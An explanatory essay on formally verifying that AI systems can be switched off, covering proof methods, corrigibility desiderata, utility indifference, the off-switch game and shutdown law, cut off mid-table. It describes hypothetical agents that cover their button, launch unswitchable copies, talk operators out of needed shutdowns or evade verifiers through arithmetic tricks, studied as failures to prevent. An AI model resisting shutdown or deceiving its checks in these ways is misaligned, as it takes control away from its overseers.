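# Proving that an AI system has an off-switch: formal verification of learned systems

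## What it means to prove something about a trained system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every case the statement covers. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, cryptographic protocols and operating systems. According to Omohundro's *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), Intel began to verify its hardware this way after a division bug in the Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Applying formal verification to a trained AI system raises the question of whether anyone could prove, given the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), that people can switch it off.

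Omohundro thought that proofs of this kind were the only responsible path. He reasoned that nobody should deploy a very powerful system without a convincing argument for its safety, and that such an argument, made fully rigorous, is a mathematical proof.

### The parts of a proof

A proof about a working system starts from a model, a mathematical description of what the system does. It also needs a specification, a precise statement of the property and the inputs and conditions for which it must hold. The proof then shows, step by step, that the model satisfies the specification.

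These arguments can be very long. seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls a machine's memory and keeps other programs apart), has 8,700 lines of C code, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the length of its proofs as around 165,000 lines. No reader could vouch for all of that, so a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the finished proof. The check works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the steps, but it cannot detect that the specification describes the wrong property.

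A proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold for the real system: the checker, the specification, the model of the system, and the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the items in one such base. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as modelled and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory without going through the processor. Computers can easily check the steps of a proof, so the developers advise anyone who doubts the result to question these assumptions first.

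### A ten-line watchdog

The watchdog below runs another program, the process, one step at a time. Before each step it reads a stop button. If someone has pressed the button, the watchdog sets a flag, leaves its loop and shuts the process down.

```
1   flag = False
2   running = True
3   while running:
4       if button_pressed():
5           flag = True
6       if flag:
7           running = False
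8       else:
9           run_one_step(process)
10  shut_down(process)
```

Here is a specification for it. In every run, once `button_pressed()` has returned true, the process takes no further step and the watchdog goes on to line 10. The specification assumes that every call the watchdog makes eventually returns, and that nothing outside these ten lines changes `flag` or `running`.

A tester would press the button in the first round, then in the fifth, then in the thousandth, and watch the process stop each time. Each test covers one run, and the number of possible runs is unlimited because the first press can come in any round. Suppose a programmer, to save time, lets the watchdog skip the check on line 6 in every millionth round and go straight to line 9. If the tester always presses the button within the first hour, ten thousand tests might all miss the fault.

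Even a finite set of cases can be too large to test in full. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...", at least while the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. The alternative is to reason from the mechanism's internal structure.

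For a loop, that reasoning uses an invariant, which is a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The watchdog's invariant is that either no press has registered yet, with `flag` false and `running` true, or a press has registered, with `flag` true and `running` false.

On the first arrival at line 3, no press has registered, and lines 1 and 2 have set the variables to match. Suppose the invariant holds on some arrival and the loop runs again. Then `running` must be true, so no press has registered and `flag` is false. If `button_pressed()` now returns true, line 5 sets the flag, line 7 clears `running`, and the watchdog skips line 9. If it returns false, the flag stays false, the process takes one step, and `running` stays true. In both cases the invariant holds on the next arrival, so by mathematical induction it holds on every arrival.

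The specification follows because, once a press registers, the process takes no step in that round, `running` is false when control next reaches line 3, and control then passes to line 10. The argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds, so it covers runs of any length. It also exposes the programmer's shortcut, because line 7 no longer runs when a press occurs in a millionth round, so the induction step fails.

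The proof guarantees a shutdown only when its conditions hold. If a single step of the process never returns, the watchdog never reads the button again, and the process keeps running even though the theorem is still true. The same can happen if the process can write to the memory where `running` is stored. The watchdog also misses a press that begins and ends during one step, unless the button holds its position.

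### Counterexamples, soundness and completeness

Most claims in this field have the same logical form: for a function f, a set X of permitted inputs, and a property ψ of outputs, ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a verifier, the program that tries to settle such a claim, usually searches for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

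*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a simple example. A program adds 1 to its input, which can be any number up to 0.1, and the claim is that the result never exceeds 1. The claim is false because an input of 0.1 gives 1.1. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all inputs, however many other trials succeed. A million successful trials with negative numbers would not prove the claim either, because trials can do that only if they cover every permitted input.

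A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A tool that reported "proved" after a million successful trials would be unsound. Soundness alone does not make a tool useful, since one that returned "unknown" for every question would be sound.

Practical tools often give up completeness to gain speed. Suppose a program computes x − x for x between 0 and 1. A crude method uses the range of each term but ignores the fact that the two terms are the same number, so it bounds the result between −1 and 1. That bound is correct, so the method is sound, but it cannot prove that the result stays below 0.5, although the result is always 0. Donaldson describes the same effect in ordinary software, where methods that discard detail stay sound but raise false alarms. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications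 for Neural Networks* (2019) describes incomplete methods as far more scalable than complete ones, which is the reason to accept this limitation.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. One of Albarghouthi's first examples is a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1), which turns 3 into 7 and −4 into 0. Large networks repeat operations about this simple billions of times.

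A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

A language model is a network that works on text. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. After the last layer the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score s, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

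p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The p_i are all positive and add up to 1. The surrounding program picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the program reaches a length limit. This loop is ordinary code outside the network, much like the watchdog. When the output also contains commands for other software, the network computes a policy, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action.

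### Why the watchdog's proof does not carry over

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can read every one of them and repeat every multiplication, so the network is not literally a black box. But Dijkstra's remedy for the black box was to use the structure of the mechanism, and he added that programmers must give their programs a useful structure if they want to demonstrate correctness. The variable `flag` in the watchdog records that someone has asked for a stop, and the invariant is a statement about that purpose. A weight of 0.0173 in the fortieth layer of a language model has no such stated purpose. Training gave it that value because doing so reduced the error, and it may contribute to thousands of unrelated behaviours.

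The network as a whole lacks a definition of correctness too. Albarghouthi contrasts it with one of the first program proofs, from 1949, in which Alan Turing showed that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. The factorial has a mathematical definition, whereas a correct translation from English to Hindi does not. People train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down, but they can still specify particular properties that a good network should have.

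A network's layered form does not by itself prevent proof. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied small networks whose weights a language model had written directly from a plain-language specification, without training. It proved 12 of 15 exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a single constant was corrected. One network checks the control digit of 16-digit card numbers. Its domain has 10^16 inputs, roughly as many as Dijkstra's multiplier, but the proof took a tenth of a second because those inputs lead to only 145 reachable internal states. The certified networks have fewer than 200,000 weights each and compute rules that an ordinary program could also compute. Still, the results suggest that much of the difficulty of proving things about trained networks comes from how their weights were produced.

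### Three separate difficulties

The first difficulty is specifying the property. "People can switch it off" might mean that a trigger halts the computation, that the model stops when asked, that it doesn't interfere with the switch, or that its copies stop too. Each reading needs its own specification. Albarghouthi considers specification harder than verification, and illustrates the problem with a network that steers an aircraft away from others. One property in the literature requires the network's score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and more than 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. A verifier can work on a statement this exact, but judging whether a list of such statements adds up to "avoids collisions" takes someone who knows aircraft. Omohundro proposed starting with highly constrained systems and properties that are easier to state, such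 as running only on specified hardware or never replicating autonomously.

Even with an exact specification, someone still has to prove that the network satisfies it. Each round of the watchdog had two cases, and each ReLU also has two, depending on whether its input is negative. The cases multiply, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. There are also too many text inputs to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens. A proof has to cover these possibilities in large groups, and it is hard to know which groups to form when the parts of the network have no stated purposes.

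The last difficulty is that a proof may assume arithmetic that the deployed system doesn't perform. When critics pointed out that his proofs assumed perfect arithmetic, Dijkstra replied that the programmer must state which properties of the arithmetic the proof relies on, and the machine must provide them. Networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0. If the subtraction is done first, the result is 1. The order of additions can vary from one machine to another, so the same network can produce different results on different machines.

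Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because they designed these networks to deceive, the result doesn't show how often verification fails for ordinary ones, but a proof of an off-switch has to allow for deception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided the problem for most of their small networks by proving that the sums stay small enough for 32-bit arithmetic to be exact in any order. Their guarantee no longer holds if the same network runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

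Physical faults can also invalidate a proof's predictions. The developers of seL4 acknowledge that a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory would do this to their proofs. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out internal bugs in the landing software. The guarantee did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. The essay concludes that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. In a reply printed with the essay, a reader objects that the proposals it criticizes also include narrower targets, such as AI hardware with a remotely operated kill switch. A proof about that switch would need a model of the device and of how someone, or the AI system itself, could tamper with it, but not of everything the AI system might do to the world.

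## What "having an off-switch" means as a formal property

An off-switch for an AI agent has four layers, and a system can have some without the others. The halting mechanism sits outside the network and, when triggered, stops the computation whatever the network outputs. Compliance means the policy itself stops when someone asks it to. Non-interference means the agent does nothing to make the switch less likely to work, or to make people less likely to use it when they need to. Inheritance means people can also switch off every copy, sub-agent or successor the agent starts.

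The layers also require different kinds of proof. Computer scientists classify such claims using terms based on the idea of a run.

### Safety, liveness and hyperproperties

A run is the sequence of states that a system passes through, one per step. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite runs. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. A run that ends is represented as an infinite run by repeating its final state forever.

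A safety property rules out some bad event. If a run σ violates the property P, there is an identifiable step i by which the damage is beyond repair, so no continuation β of the first i states satisfies P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σ[..i]β ∉ P

A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because every finite beginning α has some continuation that satisfies it:

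for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

"The agent eventually stops after a request" is a liveness property. Watching the agent ignore a request for a million steps doesn't refute it, since the agent might stop on the next step. "The agent stops within 100 steps of a request" is a safety property, because if the agent is still running after 100 steps, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A useful specification for an off-switch therefore must include a time limit.

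Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the watchdog's specification, the safety part is "the process takes no further step once a press registers", and an invariant proves it. The liveness part is "the watchdog goes on to line 10", and it depends on the assumption that every call returns. Liveness proofs usually rest on a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of instructions left before line 10.

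Some claims about a system cannot be checked by looking at each run separately. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a service whose mean response time over all runs must stay below one second. A slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. Clarkson and Schneider call such a claim a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets.

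Their main example, noninterference, comes from computer security. It requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To test it, an analyst takes a run, deletes the high-clearance commands, and checks whether the low-clearance users would still observe the same things. A leak is a difference between the two runs, so the analyst can't detect one by examining a single run.

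### A formula for each layer

The halting mechanism is a claim about machine states. For every machine state m and every sequence u of k network outputs,

triggered(m) ⇒ stopped(after(m, u))

where after(m, u) is the state that the machine reaches from m in k steps if the network produces the outputs u. In plain words, whenever someone triggers the switch, the machine is stopped within k steps. Since the formula covers every possible sequence of outputs, its proof doesn't need to know anything about the network. It is a safety property.

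Compliance is a claim about input histories. A history h is everything that the agent has observed so far, and π is its policy. For every h,

request(h) ⇒ π(h) = STOP

This is also a safety property, since one ignored request is enough to violate it. It has the same form as the claims that verifiers handle, with X as the set of histories that end in a request. For a model that picks its output at random, the conclusion becomes a lower bound on the probability of STOP, such as 0.999. request(h) is easy to define when the request is a signal on a wire. It is much harder to define for text, because the words "shut down now" might come from the operator, a stranger, or a novel that the agent is summarising.

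Non-interference compares runs. Let W be the event that the switch works, and N the event that people use it when they need to. For every history h,

Pr(W | h, π) ≥ Pr(W | h, nothing)
Pr(N | h, π) ≥ Pr(N | h, nothing)

The left side of the formula covers the runs that follow if the agent acts on its policy, and the right side covers the runs that follow if it does nothing. Both events occur outside the network, so the formula also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment used to derive an action's effects. The formula expresses a hyperproperty once the system model includes both kinds of run.

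Inheritance ranges over programs. For every run of the agent and every program q that the agent starts during that run,

switchable(q)

where switchable(q) means that q has all four layers itself, under the same operator's control. Because q must have inheritance too, the formula reaches copies of copies. On the surface this is a safety property, with the launch of an unswitchable program as the bad event. But nobody can recognise that event by looking at the step where it happens, since switchable(q) is a claim about everything q might ever do. For arbitrary programs, no algorithm can decide it.

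### Why non-interference needs a baseline

Because "less likely" is a comparison, the formula has to specify what the probability is compared with. Suppose an operator has a 30 percent chance of pressing the button this afternoon, and the chance falls to 10 percent after the agent sends a message. Attributing the drop to the agent requires knowing that it would not have happened without the message. Security researchers make this kind of comparison by deleting the commands of high-clearance users, and the natural counterpart here is to delete the agent's actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a similar baseline, an imaginary null action that leaves the state of the world unchanged.

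The baseline doesn't determine whether the message was wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that some innocent actions make a press less likely. For example, programmers might relax when they see their agent take extra care to ensure that a sub-agent accepts shutdown. A formula that compared only the probability of a press would count that care as interference. The event N therefore refers to the need for a shutdown, and somebody has to define when one is needed.

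Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. If the agent runs the power supply for the switch, doing nothing would cut the power, so almost any behaviour looks good by comparison. Similarly, once an agent has covered the button, doing nothing leaves it covered, so every later action passes. The formula detects this only if it includes the history just before the agent covered the button, which a proof starting from a snapshot taken the next day would leave out.

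Removing some of a system's possible runs can also break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a property of single runs, as Clarkson and Schneider explain. An agent might pick at random between two messages, one of which makes a needed press of the off-switch ten percentage points more likely and the other ten points less likely. On average the agent has no effect on the press, so it satisfies non-interference. If a developer then makes the choice deterministic and the agent always sends the second message, it fails, although it does nothing that it couldn't do before. A proof of non-interference may therefore no longer hold after a change that seems only to restrict the agent's behavior.

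Some comparisons between runs are not hard to check. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes self-composition, a method for checking claims about every pair of runs. The verifier builds a model that contains two copies of the system and checks them side by side. Self-composition alone does not cover a version of noninterference for systems with random or unspecified choices, which also requires that a suitable third run exist for each pair.

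### A button that nobody can press

A model with four states is enough to show how a correct proof can miss the point.

| State | What is happening |
|---|---|
| running | The agent works, and the operator can reach the button. |
| covered | The agent works, and a cover blocks the button. |
| stopped | Nothing runs. |
| copy running | The original has stopped, but a copy works on a machine that the button does not control. |

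At each step the agent acts, and then the operator may press. The specification is that if someone presses the button, the agent has stopped by the next step:

for every run and every step t, pressed(t) ⇒ stopped(t + 1)

An agent that covers the button with its first action has only one possible run, which goes from running to covered and stays there. Nobody presses the button in this run, so pressed(t) is false at every step. An "if A then B" statement is false only when A is true and B is false, so the specification is true at every step. Logicians call this vacuous truth. A sound verifier would correctly report the property as proved.

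Engineers have long faced this problem. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) discusses specifications that require each request to be acknowledged by a deadline. The requirement "stopped within k steps" has the same form. A system that never produces a request satisfies such a specification vacuously. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers (tools that explore a system's possible states) now routinely look for vacuous results, but the hand-written checks that developers place around AI agents have no equivalent.

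A simple vacuity check tests whether the button is pressed in at least one run. This catches the agent above but not one that leaves the button uncovered one day in a thousand.

A stronger specification requires that, in every state the agent can reach, if the operator tries to press the button, the agent has stopped by the next step. An agent that can cover the button fails, because trying to press a covered button changes nothing. The verifier returns the path from running to covered as a counterexample. The analyst has to model the attempt as an action by the operator. If the model instead sets the button's electrical signal to "pressed", the covering agent stops and passes, because the cover blocks only the path from the operator's hand to that signal.

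Definitions can be vacuous too. Nayebi defines a button as functional in a given state if, when the agent waits and the human replies "off", the system enters the set of shutdown states. But he defines that set to include every state that results when the agent waits and the human replies "off". Taken literally, this makes every button functional, including one whose wires the agent has cut. The remedy is to define the shutdown states independently, for instance as those in which the agent takes no further action.

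### The five desiderata

Much of the formal work on shutdown starts from a paper by Soares and colleagues. They considered agents that maximise expected utility, a numerical score for outcomes averaged over what might happen. The programmers have a utility function U_N for the agent's normal task and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function U that meets five conditions.

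| Condition on U | Layer |
|---|---|
| It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button. | Compliance |
| It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press. | Non-interference |
| It gives the agent no reason to press its own button or to cause a press. | None |
| It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. | Inheritance |
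| Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N. | None |

The list omits the halting mechanism because Soares and colleagues considered it the easy part. A programmer can make a simple agent stop at the press of a button. Problems arise when an agent is capable enough to disable the shutdown code, block the button, manipulate its programmers, or build other agents without buttons.

No layer covers the third condition, which is part of corrigibility, the broader disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting or provoking them. Soares and colleagues worried that an agent that values shutdown highly but cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

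Others doubt that the condition is necessary. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system the goal of being shut down, so that it turns itself off if it learns to escape human control. They regard the incentive to manipulate humans as a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do. The goal must still be specified exactly. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, observes that an agent that aims to press the button may find a way to press it and keep running, while one that aims to be off may find a destructive way to achieve that. He suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down by pressing the button.

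The fourth and fifth conditions are in tension. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its sub-agents switchable rather than on its task. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might then use valuable resources to repeatedly check that it can shut down.

All five conditions restrict a utility function U. A trained network doesn't come with one, and its policy may not maximise anything. A verifier with access only to the weights cannot test what U gives the agent reason to do, so it needs conditions on the network's behaviour.

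### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives three conditions of that kind. In its model, the agent makes a decision, a human then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not, and the agent makes a second decision. S = 0 means that the agent and any sub-agents have shut down, and U is now the human's utility.

Obedience requires that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

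The notation do(H = 0) means that the analyst sets the request to "shut down" in the model, whatever the human would have chosen, and works out what follows. Carey and Everitt contrast this with a weaker condition, that a request never occurs together with a failure to shut down. An agent that prevents any request from being made satisfies the weaker condition vacuously. The agent with the cover fails the stronger condition because the operator's request never gets through. An agent that has launched a copy out of the operator's reach also fails it, because S includes sub-agents.

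Vigilance is a condition on the human. Let o stand for what the human has observed, and U_{S=0} for the utility if the agent shuts down. The human is vigilant if

E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o] ⇒ H = 0

A human is vigilant if they ask for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse on average than stopping it. They may also ask when there is no need. The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, so it cannot threaten, deceive or withhold information to avoid a justified shutdown. This is one way to define precisely what it means to use the switch "when needed".

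An agent could satisfy both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If shutting it down would black out a city, a vigilant human might never request it. Caution prevents this by requiring E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where zero represents a neutral outcome, so that shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Together the three conditions guarantee that the agent does not make the human worse off on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well as immediate shutdown, and the caution condition requires immediate shutdown to have an average value of at least zero for the human.

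An agent can also stop at the right times without being under control, so good judgement about when to stop is a different property from having an off-switch. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down exactly when it should because it has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite.

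Vigilance and caution are hard to specify because both formulas contain the human's true utility function. Anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it, and would need a switch much less. Obedience is the most promising of the three for formal proof because its definition does not include the utility function, though it still requires a definition of S = 0.

That definition is hard to apply because both the predicate "stopped" and the deadline k depend on what the agent controls. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives. If it lets go of its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it dismantles everything it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days.

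### Four hard cases

The table applies the layers to the covering agent and four others. All five run on machines with a correct halting mechanism, and all but the last would output STOP if they saw a request.

| Agent | Halting mechanism | Compliance | Non-interference | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the button | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Launches an unswitchable copy, then stops when asked | holds | holds | depends on what "works" means | fails |
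| Talks its operator out of a needed press | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| Presses its own button | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Never does anything | holds | fails, unless idling counts as stopping | holds | holds |

Whether the agent with a copy meets a specification depends on small choices in how the specification is written. If the agent launched the copy yesterday and stops promptly today, it complies. If it launches the copy on receiving the request and stops one step later, it violates a formula that demands STOP at once but satisfies one that allows two steps. Whether it interferes with its switch depends on whether a "working" switch has to stop only the original process or everything the agent has started. Conitzer warns that even a system that seeks shutdown might first start other powerful systems to make sure its own shutdown succeeds.

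An agent that persuades its operator not to press the off-switch is harder to detect than one that covers the button. It may say nothing false and only omit the fact that would have led the operator to press. Its machine and its responses to shutdown requests would pass every check, so a verifier could find the fault only with a model of what the operator believes and would do. Even the vigilance condition allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt mention an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Because the agent does good on balance, a vigilant human need not stop it.

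An agent that quietly presses its own shutdown button satisfies all four layers. It also satisfies obedience, vigilance and caution, because none of them forbids an unrequested shutdown. A two-sided non-interference rule would exclude this behavior by forbidding the agent to make a press more or less likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. But the rule would also forbid the agent to report a fault in itself if the report might lead its operator to press the button. It would therefore need an exception for honest warnings, since Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent at least to notify its programmers when a safety measure breaks.

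An agent that does nothing can still violate a safety property that has a deadline, despite the usual rule of thumb, given in the software newsletter Computer Things, that a system satisfies every safety property by doing nothing. If an idle agent keeps running after a shutdown request, it has missed its deadline, and only the halting mechanism can stop it. It passes the other layers trivially, since its behaviour is the baseline for non-interference and it starts no programs that could lack a switch. It also would not report that the switch was deteriorating. Only the fifth desideratum, which requires the agent to do its job, rules it out outright.

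### What laws ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that human overseers can interrupt them. The overseers must have a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

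The stop-button wording describes a halting mechanism. The words "safe state" add a condition to the predicate "stopped", which partly answers the question about the half-built building. The text sets no deadline, so a verifier would have to get a value for k from elsewhere. Article 14 also calls for overseers to understand the system's limits and guard against relying on it too much. Those duties support vigilance, but they concern the system's design and its overseers, and the article does not explicitly prohibit an agent from influencing its operator's judgement. It also does not mention copies or sub-agents.

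California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went further on copies. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control, including unmodified copies. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern similar to caution.

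So the bill covered the halting mechanism and part of inheritance. The phrase about control limits its coverage. If an agent copied itself to a server that its developer did not control, the copy would fall outside the definition, and the developer could carry out a full shutdown while the copy kept working. This is the fourth state of the small model above. Neither law mentions compliance or non-interference. A lawyer could argue that non-interference is implied, because people do not really have the ability to stop a system that can disable its own switch. But a verifier would need that requirement in writing.

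## Theorems about idealised agents that accept shutdown

A formula for compliance or non-interference describes how an agent should behave, but gives no reason to expect that it will. Most mathematical work on shutdown looks for that reason in the goals of an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. To prove that such an agent accepts shutdown, one can prove that resisting always has lower expected utility than accepting.

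An agent that isn't specially designed to accept shutdown usually scores better by resisting it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agent needs no survival instinct to resist, because it can't achieve its objective, whatever that is, once it is off.

### Compensating the agent for a press

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI that a person in another room can blow up at the first sign of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to do this.

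Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online encyclopaedia, applies the idea to a switch that changes an agent's goal from U_X, its normal task, to U_Y, which could be shutting down. The agent should want to keep the switch working, and should want neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. Programmers could try to scale the two functions by hand until they are equally attractive, but they cannot foresee the best plan the agent will find for each. A copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, *Utility indifference*, gives Armstrong's solution, which adds a compensating term θ:

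U = U_X if nobody presses the switch
U = U_Y + θ if somebody does
θ = max E[U_X | a] − max E[U_Y | a]

Each maximum is over the actions a available to the agent. Suppose its best normal plan is worth 50 and its best shutdown plan is worth 5. Without compensation, the agent would give up as much as 45 units to block a press. With compensation of θ = 45, both outcomes are worth 50, and the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

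That proof depends on θ being correct when the switch is pressed. Suppose the 50 was an average over good luck, worth 80, and bad luck, worth 20. If θ stays at 45 while the agent learns that its luck is good, a press would leave it 30 worse off, so it has an incentive to block the switch. If it learns that its luck is bad, a press would leave it 30 better off, so it has an incentive to cause one. Recomputing θ at the moment of the press removes both incentives, but requires the designers to have a correct value for the agent's prospects in every situation.

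Even perfect compensation doesn't give the agent a reason to maintain the switch. If its utility is 50 whether or not the switch is pressed, and repairing a broken wire would reduce that by 0.01, the agent does better by leaving the wire broken. Arbital's first condition therefore fails. Soares and colleagues studied utility functions of this kind and concluded that none had yet been shown to meet all their desiderata.

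### Learning that ignores interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to estimate how much reward follows each action. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked whether such an agent will learn to avoid or seek the situations in which an operator sometimes overrides it.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends on how it updates its estimates. For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 for a trip through a corridor and 7 for a detour. The operator stops half of the corridor trips, and a stopped trip earns nothing.

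- Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, updates the value of entering the corridor with the value of whatever action came next, including forced stops. It arrives at 5 and learns to take the detour.
- Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the best action available next, even if the operator prevented it. It arrives at 10 and keeps using the corridor.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa can be made so with a small change. They extend the result to ideal agents that no computer could run, provided the environment is deterministic and computable. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the theorem also limits how often interruptions may occur. Under that limit, the agent learns the same policy it would have learned without interruptions.

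The theorem covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, not what it does about a switch it understands. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates, notes that the theorem's approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Such a description cannot represent an agent that plans to cover its button. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite table of situations and actions, with the agent trying each action in each situation repeatedly, but a neural network replaces that table with an approximation.

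### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to give the agent an incentive to keep its off-switch. In their game, an agent considers an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off; or switch itself off. The agent's goal is to maximise the human's utility, which is 0 if the agent is off.

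Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2
Switching itself off: 0
Waiting, if the human never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4.8 more than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. In general, if the human is rational, the incentive to wait is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

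Here waiting gains 6 over switching off and 4.8 over acting. Neither gain can be negative if the human is rational, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly best. The theorem holds for the same reason that free information never hurts a decision-maker.

The agent's incentive to wait depends on the press carrying information about U and on the agent being uncertain about U. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is less than acting. An agent that is sure of U has nothing to learn from the human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is optimal for such an agent only if the human is rational.

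The result also assumes that the agent already maximises the human's utility, whatever that turns out to be. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that the agent can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it could find out U some other way, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. In the example, that plan is also worth 6 if the investigation is free and accurate, and it is then better than waiting if the human makes any mistakes.

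### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

(1 − e) × 6 − e × 4.8 = 6 − 10.8e

This equals 1.2, the value of acting at once, when e = 4.8 / 10.8, or about 0.44. Above that error rate, the agent does better by its own goal if it bypasses the switch, so it does. The threshold is this high only because the agent in the example is so unsure whether the action is good. A more confident agent with the same payoffs of +10 and −12 would tolerate only a much lower error rate.

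| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
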